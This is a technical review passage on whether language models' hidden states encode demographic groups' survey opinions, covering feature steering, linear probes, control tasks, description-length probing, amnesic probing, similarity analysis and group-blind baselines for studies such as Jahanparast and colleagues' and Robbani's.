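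The researchers took the training vectors from 69,042 SubPOP prompts, at the token that names the group. They then used the F1 score to measure how well each feature identified each group. This score combines the share of a group's prompts that activate the feature with the share of the feature's activations that come from that group. A score of 1 means that the feature is active for every prompt about the group and for no others. Many features in layers 10 to 16 scored close to 1, and the probes also improve most in roughly these layers.

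The choice of token limits what these features can contain. In this kind of transformer, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The prompts name the group before they ask the question, so the vector at the word "South" can't depend on the question. It may contain general facts about Southerners, but not their answer to the question being asked.

This also makes the high F1 scores less surprising. All prompts that introduce Southerners in the same words give the same vector at that token, whatever question follows. The features therefore had to distinguish far fewer cases than the number of prompts suggests, and the group's name appears in the text. A feature that responds to the word "Muslim" shows that the model detects the word. Testing whether the feature has anything to do with Muslims' opinions requires changing it and observing the effect.

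### Steering from one group to another

The steering experiment makes such changes. Suppose the prompt is about Southerners and the aim is to get the answer the model would give for people in the Northeast. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. They select the features that mark each region. A feature qualifies if its F1 score is above 0.7 and it is more than ten times as active for its own group as for the other groups in the same category.
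2. They run the Southern prompt and set the features that mark Southerners to zero.
3. They give the features that mark Northeasterners the values from a Northeastern prompt, multiplied by a factor $\delta$.
4. They rebuild the head outputs from the changed features and let the model finish its computation.

They tried factors of 5, 10, 15 and 25, chose the best on a fifth of the data, and measured the effect on the rest. Their measure compares the steered answer $\tilde p$ with the answers that the model gives without steering for the original group, $\hat p_1$, and for the target group, $\hat p_2$:

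$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p_2 \,\Vert\, \tilde p)}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p_2 \,\Vert\, \hat p_1)}$$

$R$ is 0 if steering brings the answer no closer to the target and 1 if the steered answer matches the target exactly. When the distributions are close to each other, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between them. An answer that moves a fraction $f$ of the way toward the target then scores

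$$R \approx 1 - (1-f)^2$$

so moving halfway already gives 0.75. The last column of the table uses this approximation to translate the published ratios.

| Direction of steering | $R$ | Approximate share of the way |
|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma to college graduate | 0.942 | 76% |
| Income under $30,000 to over $100,000 | 0.893 | 67% |
| Protestant to atheist | 0.633 | 39% |
| Atheist to Protestant | 0.372 | 21% |
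| Average of 17 directions | 0.440 | 25% |

Steering worked best for education and income. It was uneven across religious groups, which Jahanparast and colleagues link to the number of strongly selective features each group has. Changing only layers 9 to 18 gave 95% of the effect of changing every layer. A single set of autoencoders covers all 22 groups, including those in categories such as region, which have no two opposite ends. This is a practical advantage over the steering directions in Kim and colleagues' study.

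The researchers did not try steering between ideological groups, because the features for these groups weren't selective enough. This gap is surprising, since other studies clearly found a left-right direction in the same kind of model. The selection rule may explain it. The rule selects features that are active for one group and inactive for the others, but a model may represent ideology as a scale, with a feature that is somewhat active for moderates and more active for conservatives. Such a feature would fail the rule even if it strongly affected the answers. The average of 17 directions therefore covers only groups with features that passed the rule.

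Choosing features by what activates them may also make steering look less effective than it can be. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features that respond strongly to a concept in the input often have little effect on the text a model generates. Selecting features by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective on a standard test. A weak result for atheists and Protestants could therefore come from changing the wrong features, even if the model does take religion into account.

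The ratio leaves out the human data. Its target is the model's own answer for the other group, which may be almost the same as its answer for the original group. In the two-number example above, the model puts 88% on "a great deal" for Democrats and 86% for Republicans. Steering that lowered the Democratic figure to 86.5% would score about 0.94, as high as the best result in the table, even though the real gap between the parties is 28 points. High ratios for education and income show that the features account for much of the difference between the model's answers for these groups, but that difference may be much smaller than the one between real people's answers.

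The experiment shows that changing these features changes the answers in a predictable direction, and in this sense the effect is causal, as Jahanparast and colleagues describe it. It is harder to say how much the model depends on the features in normal use, because the experiment multiplied them by at least five. Copying all the group information at normal strength should reproduce the target answer, so the need for a boost suggests that the selected features contain only part of what the model uses to distinguish the groups. Robbani found much smaller effects when he replaced heads' outputs in Mistral-7B at normal strength.

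Steering left the unembedding unchanged, but changes in the middle layers still reached the output. The original unembedding must therefore let some information about groups through, though it may weaken that information, as the factor of 0.1 does in the two-number example.

### What the probe learned from the surveys

The headline comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on the 22 groups' real answers to hundreds of questions, while the prompted model received only a description of one respondent and a question. Any method that trains on survey data should have an advantage over one that doesn't, even if the language model only provides a way to tell the questions apart.

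Jahanparast and colleagues reply that training the probe can't teach the model anything, because the model's weights stay frozen and its hidden states don't change. If a probe predicts the answers to new questions from those hidden states, they must already have contained the necessary information.

This is true of the model, but the prediction comes from the model and the probe together, and the probe does learn. For example, a program that lists the topics mentioned in each survey question contains no information about public opinion. But a linear probe trained on those lists may learn that questions about taxes tend to get one pattern of answers and questions about crime another. The probe would then do better than chance on new questions about taxes and crime, even though the program stayed frozen and the information about opinion came from the surveys.

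Keeping the test questions out of training doesn't prevent this. Pollsters often return to the same subjects, so the training data is likely to include questions similar to a test question about guns. A stricter split would keep whole topics out of training, or test on questions from a different polling organization, as Suh and colleagues did with the General Social Survey.

Researchers could also make the comparison fairer by putting some real survey results in the prompt. If a model gave much better answers after seeing how a few groups responded to other questions, part of the gap would come from the original prompt not making clear what kind of answer was wanted. In the comparison with LoRA, both methods already get the same kind of data, and the probe does slightly worse.

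In one respect, though, the researchers' reply is stronger than it first appears. A linear probe can't work out for itself that a group differs from others on one question and agrees with them on the next. Suppose the hidden state were simply a sum of two parts, $a_q$ for the question and $c_g$ for the group. For a question with two options, the probe's predicted log-odds would be

$$w \cdot h_{gq} = w \cdot a_q + w \cdot c_g$$

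where $w$ is the difference between the probe's weights for the two options. The second term is the same for every question. A probe that read such states would have to predict the same gap in log-odds between gun owners and non-owners on both of Pew's questions about gun violence, although the real gaps were very different. It would also get the direction wrong on about half of all questions, since the first option is sometimes the more liberal answer and sometimes the more conservative one.

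So if a linear probe predicts which questions divide two groups, and in which direction, the hidden state must already combine group and question. The probe can't have added that combination from the survey data, and the uneven training would matter much less. But a 52 to 66% reduction in KL divergence doesn't show that the probes can make such predictions, because KL divergence measures total error. Most of that error may come from getting the average answer to a question wrong, and a baseline that ignores group could also remove that part.

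## Testing whether the probe or the model has the knowledge

Researchers ran into this problem when probing models for grammar, before anyone probed them for opinions. By 2019, probes could identify the part of speech of nearly every word in a text from a model's hidden states, which suggested that the models had learned grammar. But the probes had trained on almost a million labeled words, so they could have learned the parts of speech from those labels and used the hidden states only to recognize each word.

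### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. In the real task, the probe reads a word's hidden state and picks one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of these tags at random and kept it fixed, so "dog" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it occurs. A language model can't have learned such labels from text, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

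$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with an older design than the transformer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

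The larger network's accuracy on the real tags was a tenth of a point higher, at 97.3%, but this is weak evidence about ELMo because the network could also memorize nearly all the random tags. The linear probe was the most selective of the three, but it still got 71.2% of the random tags right, far more than guessing among 45 tags would give.

Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that works by memorizing words.

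Control tasks are still in common use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, presents them as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects, however, that the best solution to a control task is pure memorization, so the task is a poor match for real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in a real sentence, but it always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether random labels measure only the probe, after a method that looked selective on other tests learned 74% of them.

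Another difficulty matters more for opinion surveys, where researchers usually test a probe on questions it wasn't trained on. If the control gave every question a random answer distribution, no probe could predict these random answers for a new question, so any opinion probe would look selective. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports a similar case, in which probes predicted statistics of short word sequences and no sequence appeared in both the training and test data. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, so selectivity was higher than the real probes' own scores. A useful control has to attach the arbitrary labels to something that appears in both training and test data, which in a survey is the group.

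### How much data the probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort behind a probe's accuracy. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a small first batch of labels uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total number of bits is

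$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_1$ is the size of the first batch, $S$ is the number of batches, and $\theta_i$ is the probe after $i$ batches. If the hidden states are clearly organized by label, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the code is short. If the probe has to memorize the labels one by one, the code is long, even when the final accuracy is high.

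On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural-network probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so selectivity was negative. But the description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. It was shorter for the real tags under all ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, whereas accuracy was higher for the random tags under eight of them.

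An opinion probe can be tested by varying the number of survey questions used to train it. If the model already represents what each group thinks, the probe should need answers to only a few dozen questions to learn to read those opinions from the model's hidden states. If the probe is instead learning the opinions from the survey, it should need examples from every topic and keep improving as researchers add more. Researchers could check this by plotting test error against the number of training questions, which would take little computation because they could reuse the same saved hidden states for every training size.

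### Information the model doesn't need

A model can also contain information that plays no part in its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so verb tense could not help with the judgment. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. In an artificial version of the task, networks even retained information about whether a string contained a letter inserted at random.

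A hidden state may retain the group named in an identity prompt in the same way.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed information from the hidden states of BERT, an early transformer from Google, to test whether the model used it. The researchers trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property in these states, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this with new classifiers until none did better than guessing. Then they let BERT predict words from the altered states. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer, but deleting this information did not reduce BERT's 94% accuracy at predicting words. Deleting the broad part of speech cut it to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy was practically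 unrelated to how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

Later work has revised the method more than its main conclusion. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the procedure for three of the six properties. For two of them, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones. With grammatical roles, such as subject and object, BERT's accuracy fell to 8.7% after the targeted deletion and to 4.7% after the random one, so the drop can't be evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. The original method had deleted too much, in this case through 779 projections. A gentler method, which deletes only one direction for each of the 41 roles, lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT does seem to use grammatical roles,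 but much less of its performance depends on them than the first experiment suggested.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked whether such interventions do what researchers intend. They trained separate probes to measure how completely an intervention changes the targeted property and how far it leaves other properties alone. They call the second measure selectivity, though not in Hewitt and Liang's sense, and define reliability as the harmonic mean of the two. They tested interventions on how BERT's hidden states mark the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. In the last layer, the two methods that erase this information had reliability scores of 0.43 and 0.46, while a method that switches singular to plural, or the reverse, scored 0.83. No method was reliable in every layer.

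Their explanation for the gap is that every English subject has grammatical number, so erasing number leaves a hidden state that no English sentence would produce. Replacing it gives a state that corresponds to an ordinary sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy". This favors experiments that exchange one group for another, as activation patching does, over experiments that erase the group. Removing a single direction, as Tam did with partisanship, is a weaker test still. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that it doesn't show whether a model needs the information, which other directions may still contain. Newer methods may do better. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies Canby and colleagues' measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reports complete replacement with a new technique, though again for grammar, not opinions.

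### A 98% improvement without any knowledge of groups

Interventions test whether a model uses information. They don't settle how much of a probe's accuracy on a survey comes from information about groups, and here a small calculation is more useful. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B answer yes to a question. The figures are realistic: in an example from *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), 59.4% of Midwesterners favor the death penalty for murder. Suppose also that the model puts 95% on "yes" for both groups. With natural logarithms, which give KL divergence in units called nats, the error is

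$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.95}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.05}\approx 0.556$$

for group A and

$$0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.95}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.05}\approx 1.145$$

for group B, or about 0.85 on average. The table compares this with other predictions.

| Prediction (yes/no) | Mean KL divergence | Reduction from the model's error | Error relative to the 50/50 guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: 95/5 for both | 0.851 | none | 42 times |
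| 50/50 for both | 0.020 | 97.6% | same |
| Groups swapped: 40/60 for A, 60/40 for B | 0.081 | 90.5% | 4 times |
| Half the gap: 55/45 for A, 45/55 for B | 0.005 | 99.4% | a quarter |

A guess of 50/50 for everybody removes about 98% of the error, although it contains no information about either group. A prediction that swaps the two groups still removes 90%. Predicting half the true gap removes less than two percentage points more than the 50/50 guess, although it cuts the error left by that guess by three quarters.

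The reason is that the error of any prediction $q$ that is the same for all groups splits into two parts. With $G$ groups and an average answer $\bar p$,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_g\Vert q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\Vert q) + \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_g\Vert \bar p)$$

The first part (0.830 in the example) is the error about the average answer, and the second (0.020) comes from ignoring the differences between groups. A probe can eliminate the first part by learning that people are less unanimous than the model's answers suggest. Only reducing the second part requires information about groups.

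The example is deliberately extreme, since few models are this confident on every question. If the model answered 60/40 for both groups, the 50/50 guess would remove only half of its error. If the groups were much further apart, at 90/10 and 10/90, it would still remove 69% of the error of a model that says 95/5. So a guess that ignores the group can produce reductions as large as the 52 to 66% that Jahanparast and colleagues report. A more informative score compares the probe with the group-blind guess:

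$$1-\frac{\text{mean error of the probe}}{\text{mean error of the group-blind baseline}}$$

It is 0 for a prediction no better than the average answer, 1 for a perfect prediction, and negative for the swapped groups in the table.

### Controls for a probe of group opinion

Survey researchers already use baselines of this kind when they test models from the outside. Chen and colleagues took the most common answer to each question from half of the respondents and used it to predict the other half. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) starts from the national result for each question and then sets a higher bar, which adds the group's usual departure from it:

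$$\hat p_{g,k} \propto \max\left(0,\; p_{0,k} + \bar\delta_{g,k}\right)$$

Here $p_{0,k}$ is the national share for option $k$, and $\bar\delta_{g,k}$ is how much group $g$ typically differs from the national share on earlier questions with the same answer format. A probe that beats the national result but not this second baseline may have learned only that, say, older people tend to choose the first option. If it beats both, it has some information about how a group differs on particular questions.

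The national result is hard to beat on a new question, because the probe was not trained on anyone's answers to it. A probe could contain real information about groups and still do worse than the national result if it misjudges the national average. A second group-blind baseline would help, an identical probe trained on prompts that don't name a group. Both probes have to estimate the national average without that data, so any advantage for the first comes from naming the group.

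When the researcher leaves the group being predicted out of the average, this baseline ranks the groups in exactly the reverse order, because the higher a group's own share, the lower the average of the others. With only two groups, it produces the swapped prediction in the table. With 22 groups the shift is small, but a probe that learned only the average of its training groups would still appear to rank them backwards. Researchers should check a probe's ordering of the groups separately from its total error, because a probe can have a low error and still order the groups wrongly. Robbani's probe on a single head of Mistral-7B came closer to the survey than the model's own answers did, yet it recovered almost none of the order of the groups on individual questions.

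Shuffling the group labels is another way to test this. For each question, the researcher randomly reassigns the 22 real distributions among the groups, with a new shuffle every time. The average answer doesn't change, so a prediction that ignores the group gets the same error with real and shuffled labels. If a probe trained and tested on the real labels does no better than one trained and tested on the shuffled labels, it is using only information about the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this type of control for probes that predict whether a step in a model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Early steps succeed more often than late ones, so the study shuffled the labels only among steps at the same position. The probes trained on real labels still beat the control in all 50 cases, so they were using more than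 the position.

A different shuffle is closer to what Hewitt and Liang did. The researcher shuffles the groups once and uses the same shuffle for every question, so that, for example, Southerners always get atheists' answers and atheists always get the answers of people with low incomes. Because these false pairings are consistent, a probe might learn them from the survey data. If it learns them as easily as the true pairings, its knowledge of what each group thinks came from the survey data, and it got little more than the group's name from the model. If the true pairings are much easier to learn, the model's hidden states already reflect the groups' real opinions.

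Some of a probe's success may come from the wording of the prompt. To estimate how much, researchers can train the same probe on the output of a small sentence encoder, a model that turns texts into vectors so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. These vectors reflect that two questions are both about guns, and that "Republican" is closer to "conservative" than to "atheist". If a probe on them predicts the survey as well as a probe on Llama's hidden states, the result is no evidence that Llama has special knowledge of public opinion. *Excess Separability* (2026) applies the same principle to detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, and requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface features. A sentence encoder is an imperfect baseline because it also learned from human text and may itself encode some opinions.

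One test is to run the probe on an untrained model, which has the same layers as the real one but random weights. Any accuracy the probe achieves there must come from the words in the prompt, the architecture and the survey data. This baseline can be strong. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, a linear probe still got 96.3% of part-of-speech tags right, less than a point below its accuracy on the trained first layer. In a similar comparison, Voita and Titov found an accuracy difference of only two points, but the description length of the labels was 192,000 bits with the trained layer and 294,000 with the random one.

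Both of these experiments kept the trained word vectors, which can contain much of what a probe finds. When Ravichander and colleagues trained their networks without ready-made word vectors, the accuracy of the tense probes fell from around 80% to just over 60%. For opinions, it would be worth probing both a network with trained word vectors and random layers, to test what the trained layers add, and a network with only random weights, to test whether training matters at all.

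The choice of test data determines which kinds of memorizing can raise a probe's score. If the test uses held-out questions, the probe can't have memorized how people answered them, but it was trained on every group and may have learned how each one tends to answer. Holding out groups prevents the probe from learning a test group's tendencies directly, but it can still repeat the average of other groups' answers to the same questions. A good score on held-out groups therefore means very little without a group-blind baseline. Holding out both questions and groups is the strictest option.

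Even then, the held-out data may still overlap with the training data. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) points out that questions from a later wave of the American Trends Panel may still go to the same people, and that each respondent belongs to several groups. If a researcher holds out Republicans but trains on conservatives, many of the same people's answers remain in the training data. To test a new group properly, the researcher would need to also hold out the groups that overlap with it most, or exclude its members when calculating the other groups' answers.

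### Can a linear probe supply the knowledge?

Defenders of linear probes can reply that many of these controls are unnecessary because a weighted sum can't infer what gun owners want. On this view, if a linear probe predicts gun owners' answers, the model must have inferred them. Hewitt and Liang's results give this view some support, since linear probes were the most selective ones they tested.

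The argument holds for one important step. A linear probe can't combine the group with the question, or work out which opinion option A stands for, so the model has to do both. But the model can do this without knowing the group's opinion. Suppose a hidden state had one number for each pairing of a group and a topic, such as "Republicans, guns". The number is 1 if the prompt is about that pairing and option A is the permissive answer, -1 if option A is the restrictive answer, and 0 for every other prompt. The model has to understand the question to produce these numbers, but it doesn't need to know what Republicans think. A linear probe can learn from the Pew survey that Republicans tend to oppose gun restrictions, and store this in its weight for that pairing. With 22 groups and 50 topics there would be 1,100 such weights, and a probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has room for all of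 them. The probe would do well on new questions about guns, using opinions it learned from the survey rather than from the model.

A linear probe also has many parameters relative to the amount of survey data. With 4,096 weights and a constant, it can fit any values for 4,097 prompts, as long as none of their hidden states is redundant given the others. Of the 7,062 prompts in Jahanparast and colleagues' set, about 4,900 would go into training, and these would be split between probes for two and three options, so each probe would train on fewer. Being linear therefore doesn't stop a probe from memorizing its training data, though penalizing large weights makes this harder and testing on held-out questions exposes it.

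Holding out whole topics would show whether the knowledge is in the probe or the model. If the training data contains no questions about guns, the weight for "Republicans, guns" never gets a useful value, and a probe that depends on such weights can't predict how the parties differ on a gun question. A probe could still succeed if the hidden state marked option A as the conservative answer and Republicans as a conservative group. The probe would then have learned from the survey only that conservative groups tend to choose conservative answers. The harder part, knowing which groups and answers are conservative, would have come from the model. Left-right labels would not be enough to predict the answers of groups that don't fit neatly on that scale, such as Muslims or Southerners, so success on a new topic for these groups would be stronger evidence that the model knows something about the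 group itself.

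## A map of groups that the model barely consults

A model could also represent groups more coarsely than by their answers to particular questions. It might place young Democrats close to older Democrats and far from older Republicans without representing what each group thinks of gun laws. Robbani looked for such an arrangement in Mistral-7B, measured how well it matches real survey data, and tested whether it affects the model's answers.

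The paper is a preprint by Robbani, an independent researcher working alone, who used free computing services and plans to release his code on publication. The exact figures deserve some caution until others have checked the results. But Robbani corrects for several errors that could make a map look better than it is, and drops one of his hypotheses when further data contradict it.

### Comparing distances instead of answers

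The method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* (2008) to compare brain activity with computer models of the brain. A point in a brain scan has no obvious counterpart among a model's units, so the researcher tabulates how much each system's responses to every pair of stimuli differ, and then compares the two tables. Such a table shows which distinctions a system emphasizes, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014). A tutorial, *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, uses two cities as an example. São Paulo is far larger than Madison, Wisconsin, but their layouts can still be compared. Language researchers have also adopted the method. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder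 Representations* (2019), for example, applied it to sentence encoders.

In Robbani's study, social groups take the place of the stimuli. His first table contains the distance between the real survey answers of every two groups $i$ and $j$:

$$D_{ij}^{\text{real}} = \frac{1}{|Q_{ij}|}\sum_{q\in Q_{ij}} W\big(p_{iq},\,p_{jq}\big)$$

$Q_{ij}$ is a set of up to 300 questions that both groups answered, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between their answer distributions. The second table contains the distance between the two groups' vectors at one location in the model:

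$$D_{ij}^{\text{model}} = 1 - \frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

This distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows with the angle between them. The result for that location is the Spearman rank correlation between the two tables. It is high if groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the model.

For example, suppose we compare four groups using an attention head that encodes a person's party but not their age. The distance between two groups is then 0 if they share a party and 1 otherwise.

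| Pair of groups | Distance between real answers | Distance in the head |
|---|---|---|
| Young and older Democrats | 0.06 | 0 |
| Young and older Republicans | 0.08 | 0 |
| Young Democrats and young Republicans | 0.20 | 1 |
| Older Democrats and older Republicans | 0.22 | 1 |
| Older Democrats and young Republicans | 0.24 | 1 |
| Young Democrats and older Republicans | 0.28 | 1 |

The rank correlation is 0.83, even though the head contains only a party label and no information about anybody's opinions. The correlation would also be perfect if a model reversed every group's views, predicting 60% in favor where the survey found 40%, because all the distances between groups would stay the same. A good map therefore shows that the model represents similar groups as similar, but it doesn't show that the model predicts their opinions correctly.

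Such a map could still be useful. A survey may include only a few dozen people from a small group, such as Asian Hindus, and a researcher could improve estimates for that group by borrowing data from similar ones. Robbani had tried this, using the model's residual stream to decide which groups were similar. It failed, partly because groups the model placed close together often didn't give similar answers. He then searched the rest of the model for a better map.

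### 169 groups and 1,089 locations

Each group in the study combines two traits, such as "aged 18 to 29 and a Democrat". Before computing any results, Robbani settled on six pairs of traits, which gave 169 groups. The survey answers come from 15 waves of the American Trends Panel. Every group has at least 30 respondents, and the median is 132.

For each group he wrote four prompts: a statement about the respondent, the same statement in the first person, a short profile, and a question about the respondent's traits with its answer. None contains a survey question. He recorded the vectors at the last token in 1,089 locations: 33 points along the residual stream, all 1,024 attention heads, and the outputs of the 32 feed-forward blocks. He also averaged the vectors from the four prompts, because the wording of any single prompt can distort the distances.

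He calculated the correlations separately for each pair of traits. When he pooled all 169 groups, the correlation for the residual stream was only about 0.17, but this figure mixes groups whose distances aren't on the same scale. With a single prompt, the correlation was about 0.50 for the age and party pair and for the education and income pair, but 0.07 for race and religion. Averaging the four prompts raised the correlation for race and religion to 0.27.

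The best attention head beat the best point in the residual stream for all six pairs. For religion and party, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.60. One reason may be that most of what the residual stream contains is unrelated to the differences between groups. The average of the 169 vectors was 95% as long as a typical one, which can happen only if they nearly all point the same way. Heads also have far fewer dimensions, which alone might have helped them. To check, Robbani made 1,024 random compressions of the residual stream to 128 numbers each and chose the best result in the same way as for the heads. The heads still did clearly better for five of the six pairs. The exception was education and income, where the best head reached 0.54, against 0.49 for the best compression and 0.51 for the full residual stream.

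### Correcting for luck and for similar words

The best of 1,024 heads will correlate with the survey data to some degree even if none of them contains anything relevant. To measure this effect, Robbani shuffled the survey data among the groups, recalculated the correlation for every head and kept the highest. Over 2,000 repetitions, the highest correlation averaged between 0.21 and 0.32, depending on the pair of traits, and in 5% of the shuffles it exceeded a threshold between 0.34 and 0.46. Chance produced a correlation of only about 0.15 in Kim and colleagues' study of 552 politicians, but it matters much more here because each of Robbani's pairs has just 18 to 33 groups. With the unshuffled data, his best heads exceeded the threshold for all six pairs.

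This shows that the best head's correlation isn't pure luck, but it is still too high, because the selection favors heads whose errors happen to raise it. Robbani therefore chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another. In one version he chose it using three of the prompts and scored it on the fourth. In the other he chose it using half of the groups and scored it on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. The "held-out" column of the table gives both results.

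| Pair of traits | Groups | Best head, uncorrected | Best head, held-out | Word similarity alone | L11 H16 after removing word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 18 | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 33 | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 30 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 28 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
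| Race and ideology | 30 | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Race and religion | 30 | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The last two columns control for similarity between the groups' names. The prompts differ only in the words for the traits, and groups with similar names often have similar opinions, so a map could match the survey simply because a language model represents the text "$30,000" as closer to "$50,000" than to "$100,000". Robbani used a small sentence encoder to build a third table of distances, and removed from the correlation whatever this table could explain. He did this for L11 H16, a head in layer 11 that had repeatedly appeared among the best.

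For education and income, the correlation of this head fell from 0.67 to 0.35, so much of that map may reflect the order of the words. The correlation also fell, to 0.44, when he used only questions that all the groups had answered. The maps for religion and party and for race and party hardly changed when he removed word similarity. The map for race and religion was weak to begin with, and the remaining correlation of 0.23 could be chance. Its best head reached 0.45 with one prompt and 0.16 with another. The choice of head was also unstable, since no head won more than 22 of the 200 random splits, compared with 87 for L11 H16 on religion and party.

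L11 H16 matched the survey better than chance for all six pairs, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.67. But Robbani noticed it because it kept appearing in the top tens, and the tests don't fully correct for that selection. A fluke is less likely because another family of models has a similar head, in a different layer.

No map could be expected to reach 1, because both tables contain errors. Robbani estimated the reliability of each table by building it twice from separate data, and combined the two estimates:

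$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{\text{survey}}\; r_{\text{model}}}$$

The survey table was almost perfectly reliable (at least 0.985), but the model's table was less so (0.72 to 0.94) because it varied with the prompts. The highest correlation one could expect between them is therefore 0.84 to 0.96. L11 H16 reached 39% of that maximum for race and religion and 74% for age and party.

These corrections don't remove the problem in the four-group example. When Robbani splits the groups into halves, young Democrats may be in one half and older Democrats in the other, so a head that registers only party would do well on both. Removing word similarity doesn't exclude such a head, because the sentence encoder responds to the words for age as well as those for party, so its table would differ from the head's. The correlation for age and party could mostly reflect that party divides Americans more than age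 does. That is real information about society, but a model could represent it without any finer knowledge of the 18 groups. Recalculating the correlation among groups of the same party would show how much of it remains.

### The probe loses to a group-blind guess

Robbani also trained probes on hidden states from prompts that include a survey question. He drew 250 questions for each pair of traits and recorded the states just before the model answered, which gave him 33,395 combinations of group and question. The probes were ridge regressions, a kind of penalized linear model that Kim and colleagues also used. He trained each probe on all groups except one, then used it to predict that group's answers.

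A probe on all of layer 11 came closer to the survey than the model's own answers did. The average Wasserstein distance to the survey fell from 0.300 to 0.211 for age and party, and from 0.352 to 0.275 for race and religion. A probe on L11 H16 alone, which used 128 numbers instead of 4,096, did at least as well for four of the six pairs and was 21 to 31% closer to the survey than the model's answers. This fits the main finding of Jahanparast and colleagues.

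Robbani then added the comparison that shows what the probe had learned. His group-blind baseline predicts that a group will answer each question the way the other groups did on average. For age and party its error was 0.133, well below the probe's 0.211. For education and income it was 0.135, compared with 0.234. The baseline beat every probe for all six pairs. In the age and party data, the guess that ignores the group removes 56% of the error in the model's answers, and the probe removes 30%. Measured against the group-blind guess, where 0 means no improvement, the probe scores

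$$1-\frac{0.211}{0.133}\approx -0.59$$

Robbani holds out groups but keeps the questions, so the baseline can average other people's real answers to the question it has to predict. Jahanparast and colleagues tested their probes on new questions, for which no such average exists. The figure of 0.133 therefore can't serve as a benchmark for their probes. Robbani's probe lost to its baseline, but that doesn't imply that theirs would lose to a suitable group-blind baseline.

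However, Robbani's probe was trained on the same answers that the baseline used. It could in principle have learned the other groups' average answers to each question and added some information about the group. It may have failed partly because it had too few weights. Robbani reduced each hidden state to 128 numbers before fitting the probe, and a linear formula with 128 weights and a constant for each answer option can't reproduce 250 arbitrary question averages. A probe on all 4,096 numbers had enough weights but did worse, with errors between 0.234 and 0.303 across the six pairs, possibly because it overfitted.

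### Almost no information about who differs on what

Robbani also tested whether the probes ranked the groups correctly. For each question, he ranked the groups by the average answer the probe predicted and compared this with the real ranking. He trained the probe on half the groups and ranked the other half, because leaving out one group at a time would have artificially reversed the ranking, with the baseline scoring about -0.99.

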